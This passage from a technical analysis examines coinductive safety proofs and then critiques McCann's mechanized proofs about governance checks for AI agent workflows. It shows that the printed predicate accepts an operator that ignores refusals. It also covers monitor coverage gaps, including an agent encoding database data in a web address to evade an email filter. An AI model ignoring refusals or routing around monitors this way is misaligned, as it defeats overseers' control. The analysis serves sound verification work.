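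Leroy and Grall keep the inductive rules for results and add a coinductive predicate for divergence. An application diverges if its function part diverges, if its function part has a value but its argument diverges, or if both have values but the function's body diverges. The proof that ω diverges assumes that it does and applies the rule for the last case, whose premise about the body is that assumption. Leroy and Grall prove in Coq that every well-typed program either has a result or diverges.

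The standard alternative is to write rules that derive an error and prove that no well-typed program derives one. If the author forgets an error rule, the theorem can still be proved but covers less than it seems to. Leroy and Grall argue that a forgotten divergence rule would probably make their own proof fail, so the author would notice. The extra rules can double the size of a definition.

Leroy and Grall also tried a simpler repair, reading the ordinary evaluation rules coinductively without adding any. An infinite derivation can then repeat any claimed result for ω, so ω evaluates to every value. But ω (0 0), which runs forever without reaching its faulty argument, still has no result, because the rule requires a value for 0 0. Leroy and Grall hoped that at least every well-typed program would have a result on this reading, but Andrzej Filinski found a counterexample. *Generalizing inference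 systems by coaxioms* (2017) adds special rules to filter out the surplus results. A conclusion counts only if it also has a finite derivation once these rules are available. In the diverging example, the only remaining result is ∞, which stands for divergence.

A greatest fixed point suits a safety predicate because such a predicate only excludes bad events, and *spin* has none. It isn't automatically the right choice for a relation that assigns results.

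### Counting steps

A program that never stops has still taken only finitely many steps at any given moment, so a safety proof can use ordinary induction on the number of steps, as Lamport's invariance proofs do. If I is the set of states that satisfy the invariant, induction on n shows that the program's state is still in I after n steps. If no state in I is bad, the program never reaches a bad state.

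This argument is coinduction in another form. Let

F(X) = the states that are not bad and whose successors all lie in X

The conditions that I contains no bad state and that steps do not leave it are together equivalent to I ⊆ F(I), so I is a postfixed point of F. Conversely, any postfixed point of F that contains the starting state is an invariant. Both proofs require finding the same set and checking the same steps. They differ only in the last line, where one uses induction on n and the other uses the coinduction principle.

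Leroy and Grall prove their type system safe by induction and also by coinduction. Both proofs use well-typedness as the invariant and rely on two lemmas: a step from a well-typed program gives a well-typed program, and a well-typed program is either a value or able to take a step. The first proof uses induction on steps to show that whatever a well-typed program reaches in finitely many steps is a value or can take another step. The second uses coinduction to show that a well-typed program "reduces safely", a predicate that holds of values and of any program that can step to another one that reduces safely. Given the lemmas, each proof takes a few lines.

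A third version says that every well-typed program either reaches a value or runs forever. Leroy and Grall need the axiom of excluded middle, by which every statement is true or false, to prove this. Rocq's built-in logic is constructive and lacks this axiom. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) explains that a constructive proof that every run either stops or continues forever would amount to a program that decides the halting problem. A safety claim doesn't have to determine whether a program stops.

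We can count events instead of states. Any violation of a safety property appears in a finite prefix, so it is enough to prove by induction on length that every finite trace is good. This works for *spin*, whose only trace is empty. But the definition of a trace must let us cut off a run anywhere, as the definition of Xia and colleagues does. McCann defines traces by an inductive relation that starts from a program's return. Under such a definition, a program that never returns, such as *faulty*, has no traces, so "every trace of *faulty* is good" would be vacuously true. A refused request has no trace either, because the refusal leads to *spin*. Adding a rule that gives every tree the empty trace would fix this. *Gov_safe* itself is coinductive and covers endless runs, but a theorem about McCann's traces covers only runs that return.

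Another option is to give the computation limited fuel, here a maximum recursion depth, and prove the claim for every amount. Leroy and Grall define Cₙ(a) as the outcome of running the program a to recursion depth n, which is a value, an error, or ⊥ if the program did not finish within that depth. A program is safe if no Cₙ(a) is an error, and we can try to prove this by induction on n. It diverges if Cₙ(a) = ⊥ for every n, and Leroy and Grall prove that this agrees with their coinductive definition of divergence. *A Comparison of Big-step Semantics Definition Styles* (2020) also notes that functional big-step semantics, which defines a language by an interpreter of this kind, can handle divergence.

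### When "safe for n steps" is enough

A step-indexed predicate puts the number into the property instead of the program. Let U be the set of all pairs, and apply F to it repeatedly. F(U) contains every pair that is not itself a violation. F(F(U)) contains those that also lead only to pairs in F(U). In general, Fⁿ(U) contains the pairs from which no violation is reachable in fewer than n steps. For the permission rules, being safe for every n is the same as being safe in the coinductive sense, by a general fact:

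If F(X) is the set of allowed pairs whose successors all lie in X, then νF is the intersection of the sets Fⁿ(U) for all n ≥ 0.

The permission rules have this form, since they exclude only an act without permission and otherwise require every successor to be safe.

One half of the proof is by induction on n. The base case, νF ⊆ U, is immediate. For the inductive step, if νF ⊆ Fⁿ(U), then νF = F(νF) ⊆ Fⁿ⁺¹(U), because F is monotone. So νF lies in every Fⁿ(U), and therefore in their intersection, which we call L.

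For the other half, take any s in L. It is in F(U), so it is allowed. Let s′ be any successor of s. For every n, s is in Fⁿ⁺¹(U) = F(Fⁿ(U)), so s′ is in Fⁿ(U). Therefore s′ is in L. Since s is allowed and all its successors are in L, s is in F(L). Thus L ⊆ F(L), so L is a postfixed point and L ⊆ νF.

The proof works for finitely or infinitely many successors because "for every n, every successor" means the same as "for every successor, every n".

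We can now prove *loop* safe by ordinary induction on n. Let R be the set of three pairs from the coinductive proof. The base case, R ⊆ U, is trivial. The three checks showed that R ⊆ F(R), so if R ⊆ Fⁿ(U), then R ⊆ F(R) ⊆ Fⁿ⁺¹(U). We need coinduction only to prove the general fact, and we don't need it at all if we define "safe" as "safe for n steps, for every n".

The same applies to *gov_safe*, because its rules require safety after both answers to a check and after every result of an effect. McCann's proof of his main theorem takes 213 lines and nests one coinduction inside another. The outer one follows the program, and the inner one follows the code that carries out a single request, since that code may itself perform endlessly many effects. An induction on n could handle both, but it would still need one statement about all the trees that arise along the way, which is the hard part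 of the proof.

Coinduction does save the work of counting steps. Let *bad* be a tree that begins with an Act, and suppose that the agent has no permission. The pair (none, bad) is not in F(U). But (none, Tau bad) is in F(U), since its violation is one step away, and it drops out only at F²(U). The two trees perform the same events, yet they differ at n = 1. In a proof that counts steps, anyone who replaces a piece of code with one that takes more or fewer silent steps has to adjust the numbers in every lemma that mentions that code, whereas a coinductive proof has no such numbers.

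### When it is not enough

Suppose that we want to know whether a state has an infinite run. The function is then the one from the small graph in the previous section:

F(X) = the states with at least one successor in X

*Flag-Based Big-Step Semantics* (2016) defines infinite computation by reading the same single rule coinductively. Fⁿ(U) contains the states that begin a run of n steps.

Let r be a state with infinitely many successors c₁, c₂, c₃, …, where cₖ begins a single chain that stops after k steps. For any n, r has a run of n steps through cₙ, so r is in every Fⁿ(U). But every run from r must go to some cₖ at its first step, and it can last only k more steps. Hence r has no infinite run and is not in νF.

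The earlier proof fails at the choice of a successor. For every n, some successor of r is in Fⁿ(U), but no single successor is in all of these sets. If there are no other states, the intersection of the Fⁿ(U) is {r}, while F({r}) is empty, so the intersection isn't a fixed point.

Suppose a program reads a number k, takes k silent steps and returns. It halts on every input, but for every time limit, some input makes it run longer. The lack of a time limit that holds for all inputs therefore doesn't show that a program can run forever.

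The problem does not arise when each state has finitely many successors. If a state is in every Fⁿ(U), at least one of its successors must be in Fⁿ(U) for infinitely many n. These sets shrink as n grows, so that successor is in all of them. This is why fuel is enough to define divergence in Leroy and Grall's language, where each program has at most one next step.

Bisimulation also involves a choice, because one program must have *some* step that matches the other's. Suppose a state r′ has the same successors as r, plus one that begins an endless chain. For any fixed number of steps, r can match a move into the endless chain by moving into a long enough finite one. So r and r′ are equivalent under Milner's original definition, which works in stages. But they are not bisimilar, because every chain available to r eventually stops. We need the greatest fixed point itself to decide such cases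 correctly.

### Replacing coinduction by induction in practice

Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee (2023), in *Inductive Reasoning for Coinductive Types*, built AlgCo, a Coq framework based on finite approximation. They start from a problem like the one with ω. If we define the sum of an infinite stream of non-negative numbers by coinductive rules and allow silent steps, the rules give a stream of only silent steps every possible sum. Paco does not help, they point out, because it also produces a greatest fixed point. In AlgCo the user defines the sum of a finite list by ordinary recursion, and the sum of a stream is the least upper bound of the sums of its finite prefixes. Every stream then has exactly one sum, which may be infinite.

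AlgCo classifies properties similarly. It calls a property cocontinuous if it holds of an infinite object exactly when it holds of every finite approximation in a sequence that converges to the object, and continuous if it holds of the object exactly when it holds of at least one of those approximations. The main example is a version of the sieve of Eratosthenes that produces an endless stream of primes. The property that every number in the stream is prime is cocontinuous, and the property that a given prime appears in the stream is continuous. Bagnall and colleagues prove both by reasoning about finite approximations.

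AlgCo covers streams and trees with finite branching, but not trees that are infinite in both depth and breadth. An agent that calls a language model can have such a tree, with a branch for every possible text. AlgCo can't handle these trees because it approximates the object itself, and a finite approximation must not be the limit of a series of smaller ones. A tree with infinitely many branches fails this condition even if it is only one level deep, because we can approach it by filling in one branch at a time. The sets Fⁿ(U) avoid the problem because they limit how far we check the property and leave the tree whole. AlgCo also relies on additional axioms, including excluded middle, and some of its basic definitions, such as the ordering of streams, are still coinductive.

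A claim that every program is safe needs a predicate that allows infinite behaviour, but it does not always need an explicit coinductive proof.

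## What does the 2026 proof about AI agent workflows establish?

McCann's main theorem is true, but under the rules he prints, it establishes much less than he claims. He wants to show that an AI workflow affects the outside world only with permission. The theorem shows only that no effect comes before the first check, so it would still hold if the system ignored every refusal. The system he describes does not ignore refusals, and we can prove a stricter theorem about it that covers them.

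*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* is an April 2026 company preprint by McCann alone. Rocq has checked three of its five main results, including the safety theorem. McCann marks the other two as proved on paper, although according to Mashin's *Research* page, which lists seven papers, all the proofs are machine-checked.

### Requests, checks and effects

A program in McCann's model is an interaction tree whose events are requests, called directives. There are 14 kinds. Ten of them ask for something to happen:

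- a call to a language model, to another Mashin program, or to an outside tool through the Model Context Protocol
- a web request, a GraphQL query or a WebSocket operation
- a file, database or memory operation
- the execution of a command

The other four record a step, broadcast a message, emit an event or report an observation, and they return no information. A program's type, which Rocq checks, allows only directives as events. "Every program" in the theorem therefore means every tree of directives, including infinite ones.

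McCann's base handler turns each directive into a tree of actual input and output (I/O) events. One directive may need several events. For example, a handler might carry out a web request by sending a message and then waiting for the reply.

The operator Gov takes a base handler h and puts checks around it. For a directive d it works like this:

```
Gov h d = ask TrustCheck, PermissionCheck, PhaseValidation, PreHooks
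          if all four answers are yes:
              run h d, which returns some result r
              issue Guardrails, ProvenanceRecord, EventBroadcast
              return r
          otherwise: spin
```

Gov runs the four checks in order. If one returns "no", Gov skips the rest and the program takes silent steps forever. The three events after the effect are records. In the model they are the same kind of event as the checks, but Gov discards what they return. "Guardrails" is one of these records, so it can't prevent the effect, despite its name.

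*Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) describes a small workflow with three directives, which ask a language model for a plan, store the plan and send it to an external tool. The workflow then returns the tool's response. If every check passes, Gov adds twelve checks and nine records to the three directives. If PermissionCheck refuses the call to the tool, the last two events in the run are a yes from TrustCheck and a no from PermissionCheck. The tool never receives the plan, but the plan remains in storage because Gov doesn't undo earlier effects.

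The model does not specify how the checks produce their answers. The theorem covers both possible answers to every check, so it holds for any policy, including one that approves everything.

### The safety rules and the theorem

The predicate *gov_safe* is a greatest fixed point, like the permission rules for *loop*. It applies to pairs (p, t), where t is a tree of checks, records and I/O events, and the flag p is *true* if I/O is currently allowed and *false* if it isn't. In the notation used for *loop*, the rules that McCann prints are:

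```
(p, Ret r)          is safe
(p, Tau t)          is safe if (p, t) is safe
(p, Vis check k)    is safe if (true, k yes) and (true, k no) are safe
(true, Vis io k)    is safe if (true, k x) is safe for every result x
```

Here *check* can be any of the four checks or three records. There is no rule for (false, Vis io k), so a tree that begins with I/O is unsafe if the flag is false. McCann proves this as a separate lemma in three lines of Rocq, which he calls "the most important in the entire development" because they show that the predicate doesn't accept everything.

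His main theorem concerns *interp* (Gov h) t, the tree we get when Gov carries out every directive of the program t:

> For every base handler h, every program t and both values of p, the pair (p, *interp* (Gov h) t) is safe.

McCann also applies the theorem to programs that supervise other programs. He labels an ordinary program level 0, a program that calls it level 1, and so on. Programs at every level have the same type, so the theorem covers them all at once. He says this proof is simple by design.

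### The proof, case by case

The assumption in the outer of the two nested coinductions is the theorem itself, for every program and both values of p. There are three cases, depending on how the program begins.

If the program has returned, so has the governed tree, and the rule for Ret applies. If the program takes a silent step, the governed tree takes one too, and the outer assumption covers the rest of the tree.

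In the third case, a directive d, the governed tree begins with TrustCheck. The rule for checks requires both branches to be safe with the flag set to true. The "no" branch is *spin*, which is safe whatever the flag's value. The "yes" branch leads to PermissionCheck, then PhaseValidation, then PreHooks, and the same argument applies to each. After all four checks return "yes", the base handler starts to run with the flag still true.

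The handler's own tree may be infinite. For example, the handler for a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions, might keep reading forever. To cover such handlers, the inner coinduction shows that for any tree s of I/O events, the tree that runs s, issues the three records, and then continues with the program is safe with the flag set to true. This proof also has three cases.

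- If s takes a silent step, the inner assumption covers what remains.
- If s performs an I/O event, the rule for I/O applies because the flag is true. The flag stays true, so the inner assumption covers what remains after every possible result.
- If s returns, the three records follow, each justified by the rule for checks. A silent step then leads back to the program, and the outer assumption covers the rest.

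The inner coinduction relies on a handler's second I/O event being as acceptable as its first. McCann explains that a handler may perform several operations because the checks have already happened.

### What the predicate requires

The following derivation is new here. It uses only the rules as McCann prints them, and no proof assistant has checked it.

Let R be the set of all pairs (true, t), where t is any tree of checks, records and I/O events. We verify that each pair in R follows by the rules from pairs in R.

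- (true, Ret r) needs nothing further.
- (true, Tau t) needs (true, t), which is in R.
- (true, Vis check k) needs (true, k yes) and (true, k no), which are both in R.
- (true, Vis io k) needs (true, k x) for every x, and all of these are in R.

So R ⊆ F(R), and by the coinduction principle *gov_safe true* holds of every tree. This is because every kind of event has a rule while the flag is true, and no rule sets the flag back to false.

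A tree that begins with a check satisfies *gov_safe false* if both of its branches are safe with the flag set to true. Every tree is safe once the flag is true, so such a tree always passes, whatever comes after the check. A tree that begins with I/O fails, and silent steps change nothing. So *gov_safe false* holds of a tree exactly when its first event, if it has one, is not I/O.

Here is a tree that passes:

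```
defiant = Vis TrustCheck (answer => rampage)
rampage = Vis Delete (result => Tau rampage)
```

This program asks once, ignores the answer and then keeps deleting things forever. The three pairs (false, defiant), (true, rampage) and (true, Tau rampage) form a postfixed point, so *defiant* satisfies *gov_safe false* even when the answer is no. It would fail even the looser of the two permission properties from the small agent, because that property requires a yes before the first act.

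McCann concludes from his lemma and theorem that programs that bypass governance fail the predicate, but this is true only of programs that perform I/O before any check.

Gov never produces a tree like *defiant*. But since the predicate accepts *defiant*, the theorem would not reveal a mistake in Gov that produced one. Consider a careless operator:

```
Ignore h d = ask TrustCheck
             run h d, whatever the answer
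```

The main theorem still holds if we replace Gov with Ignore, because the first directive of any program turns into a tree that begins with TrustCheck, and the rules accept everything after that. So the theorem doesn't depend on Gov's refusal branch, the other three checks or the records.

Ignore also meets the three axioms that define governance operators in general in McCann's *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution*. One is the safety theorem. Another requires governance to leave a program's results unchanged when every check passes, which Ignore does. The third requires handlers that behave alike to still behave alike after the operator wraps them, and Ignore meets it because it adds the same question to both. Under the printed rules, an operator that ignores every refusal therefore counts as a governance operator, and every theorem that McCann derives from the axioms applies to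 it.

These rules make the nested coinduction unnecessary. One short coinduction shows that *gov_safe true* holds of every tree. Another follows the program's silent steps up to its first directive, where the first check is enough to complete the proof. McCann's much longer proof follows each request through all four checks, the effect and the records, as a proof for a stronger predicate would have to.

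### The definition in the companion paper

McCann repeats the main theorem in *Algebraic Semantics*, but there he defines *gov_safe* differently:

```
(p, Vis check k)    is safe if (true, k yes) and (false, k no) are safe
(true, Vis io k)    is safe if (false, k x) is safe for every result x
```

The flag now takes the value of the answer, and each I/O event resets it to false. If we read *true* as *fresh* and *false* as *none*, these are the permission rules for *loop*. Each I/O event must follow a yes, with only silent steps in between. *Defiant* and Ignore both fail this requirement, as they should.

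But now the main theorem is false. Take a base handler that carries out a web request with two I/O events, first Send and then Receive, and a program that makes one web request. On the branch where all four checks pass, the flag develops as follows:

| Event | Flag before | Flag after |
|---|---|---|
| TrustCheck, yes | false | true |
| PermissionCheck, yes | true | true |
| PhaseValidation, yes | true | true |
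| PreHooks, yes | true | true |
| Send | true | false |
| Receive | false | no rule applies |

No rule justifies the pair in which Receive comes next with the flag false, so the starting pair is not safe either. This derivation is also new to this report. The theorem covers every base handler, so one such handler refutes it. Handlers that send something and wait for a reply are not unusual.

The theorem does hold for handlers that perform at most one I/O event per directive, but the definition still has a gap. It treats records like checks, so when EventBroadcast returns yes after an effect, the flag opens for another effect that no check has approved. A yes from PreHooks also cancels an earlier no from TrustCheck. Gov allows neither, but an operator that did could still satisfy the definition.

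### Which definition did Rocq check?

*Algebraic Semantics* also contains a theorem about traces that helps narrow the possibilities. McCann calls a trace well-governed if every I/O event in it comes after at least one check that passed. He claims that governed execution produces well-governed traces, and names the theorem *gov_safe_implies_governed_traces*. If the theorem is what its name suggests, it is false under the main paper's rules. A program that runs a check that fails, then performs one effect and returns, satisfies those rules, but its trace contains no check that passed. Under the companion paper's definition, the trace theorem is true but the main theorem is false.

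Both theorems would hold under a mixture of the two definitions, in which the flag takes the value of the answer and I/O leaves the flag unchanged.

| Flag after a check | Flag after I/O | What *gov_safe false* requires | Main theorem for every handler | Trace theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true (main paper) | true | the first event is not I/O | true | false |
| the answer (companion) | false | every I/O event directly follows a yes | false | true |
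| the answer (mixture) | true | the latest answer before each I/O event is yes | true | true |

If Rocq accepted the main theorem as McCann states it, then the definition it checked can't be the companion paper's, barring a bug or a contradictory axiom. The main paper and McCann's *Effect-Transparent Governance* also both print Rocq code for the I/O rule, and the flag stays true in both. *Effect-Transparent Governance* adds that "governance events grant permission", without mentioning their answers. Rocq therefore most likely checked the main paper's weak rules.

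The papers still leave it unclear which definition Rocq checked, because the code printed in them is not always an exact copy of one set of files. For example, a function that classifies directives in *Effect-Transparent Governance* includes LLMCallStream, which is not among the 14 directives that McCann lists. The papers also report 454 theorems in 36 modules, while Mashin describes its public repository as 548 theorems in 32 modules. A reader has to look at Safety.v, in the version that Mashin compiled, to see whether the premise of the rule for checks is `F true (k b)`, as in the main paper, or `F b (k b)`, which uses the answer b. The exact statement of the trace theorem is in TraceSemantics.v.

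An outside reviewer could do this in an afternoon, but no independent review of the proof seems to have appeared. The forum post *Building Governance on Sand* (Yanjiang, 2026) discusses a companion preprint about behavioural rules for AI and endorses its conclusion, but it does not review the safety proof.

### A predicate that Gov does satisfy

McCann needs a predicate that allows a handler several I/O events per directive, but only after all four checks have passed. We can get one by replacing the flag with a count n, from 0 to 4, of the checks passed so far. This definition and its proof are also new here, and Rocq has not checked them.

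```
(n, Ret r)          is safe
(n, Tau t)          is safe if (n, t) is safe
(n, Vis next k)     is safe if (n + 1, k yes) and (0, k no) are safe
(n, Vis other k)    is safe if (0, k yes) and (0, k no) are safe
(4, Vis io k)       is safe if (4, k x) is safe for every result x
```

*Next* is check number n + 1 in Gov's order, so its rule applies only while n is below 4. *Other* is any other check or record.

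I/O has a rule only when n = 4. The count reaches 4 only after four yes answers in a row, in the right order, and it returns to 0 at the next check or record. So in any trace, every run of consecutive I/O events comes directly after the four yes answers. A refusal also sets the count to 0, and the program must then pass all four checks again before it can perform I/O.

*Defiant* fails because the count is at most 1 when it begins to delete. *Ignore* fails for the same reason. A version of *Gov* also fails if it leaves out one of the checks or continues after a refusal.

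The theorem for Gov is:

> For every base handler h and every program t, the pair (0, *interp* (Gov h) t) is safe.

To prove it, fix h and write W(t) for *interp* (Gov h) t. Let R contain the following pairs, for all programs t, all directives and all trees s of I/O events:

- (0, W(t)) and (0, Tau W(t))
- (n, the rest of Gov's work on a directive after n yes answers), for n = 1, 2 and 3
- (4, the tree s, then the three records, then the rest of the program)
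- (0, the remaining records, then the rest of the program), once the first record is done
- (0, spin)

We start with (0, W(t)). If t returns or takes a silent step, so does W(t), and the pair is justified at once. If t begins with a directive, W(t) begins with TrustCheck, which is the next check when n = 0. A yes leads to the pair with n = 1, and a no leads to (0, *spin*). The other three checks work the same way, each raising n by 1 or leading to *spin*. After the fourth yes, n = 4 and the remaining tree is the handler's tree for this directive, then the records, then the rest of the program. That pair is in R, because R includes such a pair for every s.

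While the handler runs, its silent steps and I/O events leave n at 4 and lead from one tree s to another, so we stay in R. If the handler returns, the first record is Guardrails, which sets n to 0 whatever it returns because it is not one of the four checks. The other two records leave n at 0. A silent step then leads to W(t′), where t′ is the rest of the program, and (0, W(t′)) is in R. Finally, *spin* leads back to itself. Hence R ⊆ F(R), and the theorem follows.

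This is McCann's argument with a count instead of the flag. The set R contains the handler's intermediate trees as well as the program's, so one coinduction is enough. A proof in Rocq could keep his nested structure and would probably need only modest changes to his script.

The stricter predicate still allows a handler unlimited I/O for each directive. A handler that never returns can keep acting forever after four yes answers, and Gov never reaches the records. To require a separate permission for every I/O event, as the companion paper does, McCann would have to change Gov to also insert checks between the handler's own events.

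Neither predicate connects a permission to a particular effect. In the deployed system, the answer to a check depends on the directive. Untrusted code can't make web requests, for example. But in the model, a check event contains only the name of its stage, such as TrustCheck, and not the directive. The theorem also covers every base handler, including one that deletes a file when it receives an approved request to read it. The governed tree then contains four yes answers followed by a deletion, and it still counts as safe, even under the stricter rules. To exclude this case, McCann would have to include the directive in the check event and specify which I/O events each directive permits.

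## What does a "coterminous boundary" claim, and how much of it is proved?

McCann claims, based on the safety theorem, that the limits of what programs can do in Mashin and the limits of what the checks cover are "coterminous", meaning that they coincide. One half of this claim, that the checks cover everything a program can request, is the safety theorem itself. The other half, that every governed program is expressible, is true by definition on one reading of his sets and false on the others.

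### Two boundaries and three regions

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann defines two boundaries for any system that acts on the world. The expressiveness boundary contains all the effects the system can produce, as determined by its programming language, its interfaces and the services it can reach. The governance boundary contains all the effects that the system's rules and checks cover. Different teams usually maintain the two boundaries, so they stop matching, which leaves three regions. Effects inside both boundaries are under control. Effects that the system can produce but no check covers are the risk. McCann calls rules about effects that the system can't produce "theater".

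McCann's example is an agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent queries the database, encodes the sensitive result in a web address and opens that address in the browser, which the filter doesn't check. The filter also searches email subjects for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to any, so that rule is theater. He grants that such rules can satisfy a regulator or prepare for a later capability, but they prevent nothing now and can make the coverage look better than it is.

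Adding another filter narrows the gap but may not close it. As an illustration, McCann supposes that a monitor covers 99% of the pathways an agent can use. Over 100 independent actions, the chance that at least one goes unmonitored is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This figure doesn't estimate the actual risk, because it assumes that the agent picks a pathway at random for each action. In practice, an agent might use only monitored tools, or an attacker controlling it might try the unmonitored pathways first.

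A system has coterminous governance, in McCann's definition, if it meets two conditions:

1. Safety: every effect that the system can express passes through a governance boundary.
2. Sufficiency: the system's primitives, which are its basic building blocks, can express every computation of the kind the system is meant for.

If both hold, he concludes, the two boundaries are equal.

### The case for a single gate

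Suppose programs can't send anything themselves and can only hand directives to one gate, which decides on each directive and carries out those it allows. The gate's designer then doesn't have to foresee that an agent might hide data in a web address, because the browser's request reaches the gate like any other.

The same goes for combinations of actions. An agent with ten tools can make 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty calls, too many for anyone to review, but each step is still one of the 14 kinds of directive. If engineers connect a new tool, its calls reach the gate from the first day because the program has no other way to use it, whereas with separate filters someone has to remember to extend them.

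McCann says his contribution is to apply this separation to AI workflows and to prove what follows from it. He doesn't claim to have invented the separation. Programs have long sent queries to a database and system calls to an operating system instead of accessing the disk directly.

Coverage means only that the request reaches the gate. A gate that checks only whether this agent may browse the web would approve the address with the stolen data in it. McCann says that a structurally governed system with a bad policy will carry out that policy.

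### The sets E and G

*Algebraic Semantics* restates the claim as an equation between two sets of programs, E = G. McCann describes them as follows:

- E contains the expressible programs, which a programmer can compose from four primitives. CODE computes without requesting anything, REASON calls a language model, MEMORY stores or recalls data, and CALL runs another Mashin program. He adds that these programs are trees of directives.
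- G contains the governed programs. A program t is in G if, for every base handler h, the tree *interp* (Gov h) t satisfies *gov_safe* with the flag initially false.

The inclusion E ⊆ G is the safety theorem. It holds for every tree of directives, so it holds for the expressible ones however we define them.

McCann argues for G ⊆ E in one sentence, on the grounds that Gov takes directive programs as input, so every governed program is the image of an expressible one. None of the three parts of his theorem *boundary_equivalence* states this inclusion. Whether it is true depends on what the two sets contain.

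If E contains all trees of directives, the inclusion is trivial, because G is by definition a set of such trees. We therefore learn nothing about governance from it. If Gov left out all its checks, many programs would drop out of G, but the remaining programs would still be in E.

If E contains only the programs built from the four primitives, the inclusion of G in E is false. The primitives can emit only the directives LLMCall, MemoryOp and CallMachine, and combining them by McCann's sequencing, branching and bounded repetition adds no other kinds. A program that makes one web request is therefore not in E, but it is in G by the safety theorem.

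McCann could widen CALL to include web requests, which *Effect-Transparent Governance* classes as call events. But that paper puts observations in a separate class, so a program that only reports an observation would still be missing. An agent that makes requests forever would also be missing, because finitely many compositions and bounded repetitions allow only finitely many requests in any run.

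The word "image" suggests yet another reading, in which E contains the trees that Gov produces and G contains all trees of checks, records and I/O events that satisfy *gov_safe*. Take a tree that asks the four checks in order, performs one effect after four yes answers, and returns. After any "no" it returns at once. This tree is safe under every definition in the previous section, including the strict one that counts the checks. But Gov never produces it, because Gov always issues three records after an effect. (None of these counterexamples is in McCann's papers, and Rocq has not checked them.)

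### What the record contains

McCann collects his supporting results in a structure called CoterminousRecord. It has five fields, and he proves that all five can be filled.

| Field | What it states | Where the proof comes from | Inclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ct_safety | Every program is safe when Gov carries out its directives | the main safety theorem | E ⊆ G |
| ct_nontrivial | A tree that begins with unchecked I/O is not safe | the three-line lemma | neither |
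| ct_turing | Every translated register-machine program is safe under Gov | ct_safety | E ⊆ G, for these programs |
| ct_subsumption | Gov is safe with any handler, even one that filters content, but unchecked I/O is not safe | the safety theorem and the lemma | E ⊆ G again |
| ct_cognitive | Each of five cognitive capabilities has a primitive that realizes it | a mapping from capabilities to primitives | neither |

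The rejected tree in ct_nontrivial contains I/O events, so it isn't a directive program and belongs to neither set. The field shows only that *gov_safe* rejects something. The five capabilities in ct_cognitive are compute, remember, reason, act and observe. Finding a primitive for each is useful for describing the language, but it doesn't show that every rule in a policy corresponds to something a program can do.

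So the record contains the safety theorem, the lemma, two consequences of these, and the mapping. No field states G ⊆ E.

### Computing everything is not doing everything

In *Mechanized Foundations*, McCann argues for the second inclusion in a different way. He says that because the primitives are Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory), every policy has a program that exercises the capability it governs, which would rule out theater if it were right.

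But a Turing-complete language may not let programs perform every effect the policy covers. Suppose we remove web requests from the language and keep the policy's rule about them. The language is still Turing-complete, because McCann's construction uses only CODE, MEMORY and CALL. A program can still compute the full text of a request, but it can't issue the directive, so the rule now covers an effect that no program can express. The altered system still meets both conditions of McCann's definition, yet its two boundaries differ.

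McCann's *Effect-Transparent Governance* supports this objection by proving that the primitives form a strict hierarchy. Each new primitive emits events that no combination of the earlier ones can produce, so computing power can't make up for a missing kind of effect.

To exclude theater, one would have to show that every capability a policy can mention is required by some directive. This would be a short check, since McCann's model has only eight capabilities and 14 directives. He reports an exhaustiveness theorem for the opposite direction, which shows that the mapping covers every directive.

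The proof of Turing completeness uses register machines, which are simple computers with three instructions: add one to a register; subtract one from a register, or jump to another instruction if the register is zero; and halt. McCann translates each machine into a program that keeps its registers in MEMORY.

The field ct_turing states only that the translated program is safe. Since the translation produces a tree of directives, this is a special case of ct_safety and needs no argument about registers. The field would still hold if the translation turned every machine into *spin*. A separate theorem shows that the translated program computes the right result, assuming the memory handler stores and recalls values correctly.

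The translation also takes a number called fuel, which limits how many instructions the program simulates. A fuel of 1,000 is enough for a machine that halts after 900 instructions. But nobody knows how much fuel is enough for a machine that stops only when it finds an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, because nobody knows whether it ever halts. A Turing-complete language should have a single program that runs for as long as the machine does, whereas McCann gives a separate, bounded program for each amount of fuel. He mentions the fuel among the limitations of his results.

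This defect is easy to repair. The translation could refer to itself after each instruction, as *loop* does after each round, which would produce a single, possibly infinite tree. The safety theorem already covers that tree. The proof that the translation computes correctly would need more work, because the machine might never return a result to compare.

### Rice's theorem and what a monitor can decide

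McCann also argues that approaches based on judging a program's behaviour can never close the gap between the boundaries. He relies on Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to compliance with a policy if some programs comply and others don't.

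No algorithm can always tell from a program's code whether the program complies with the permission rule. For any computation M, we can write a program that runs M silently and then performs an Act without asking. This program breaks the rule exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that could always detect violations would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

McCann infers that no static analysis, which examines a program before it runs, can determine in general whether the program will violate a policy. That is correct if the analysis must be right about every program. But a type checker can reject some harmless programs and still never accept a forbidden one, so Rice's theorem doesn't imply that some risk must remain. McCann's own language relies on this, since its type checker rejects a program that contains direct I/O, even in a line that would never run.

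He also infers that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate the policy. This is true if the monitor has to predict the action, but it can instead wait for the program to request one. In the construction above, if M never halts, there is nothing to stop. If M halts, the program requests an Act, and the monitor blocks it because there is no unused permission. However complicated M is, the monitor only has to remember whether there is an unused permission.

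Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such monitors can enforce. He considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break the policy. Firewalls belong to this class, as do most of the protection mechanisms in operating systems. His argument has three steps:

- The monitor sees only one run, so the policy must judge each run separately.
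- It can't see the future, so it must stop a run whose beginning is unacceptable, even if the program might have made up for it later.
- It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property in Lamport's sense. Access control and a maximum waiting time for a resource both qualify, but a guarantee that nobody has to wait forever does not. A ban on information flow doesn't meet the first condition, because whether one value reveals another depends on how the two vary together across many runs.

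Gov fits this description because a refused program falls into *spin*, which is the same as termination to the outside world. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) points out that a monitor must be able to look at least one step ahead to intercept a bad event. Gov can do this because it separates requests from effects, so a directive arrives before anything has happened.

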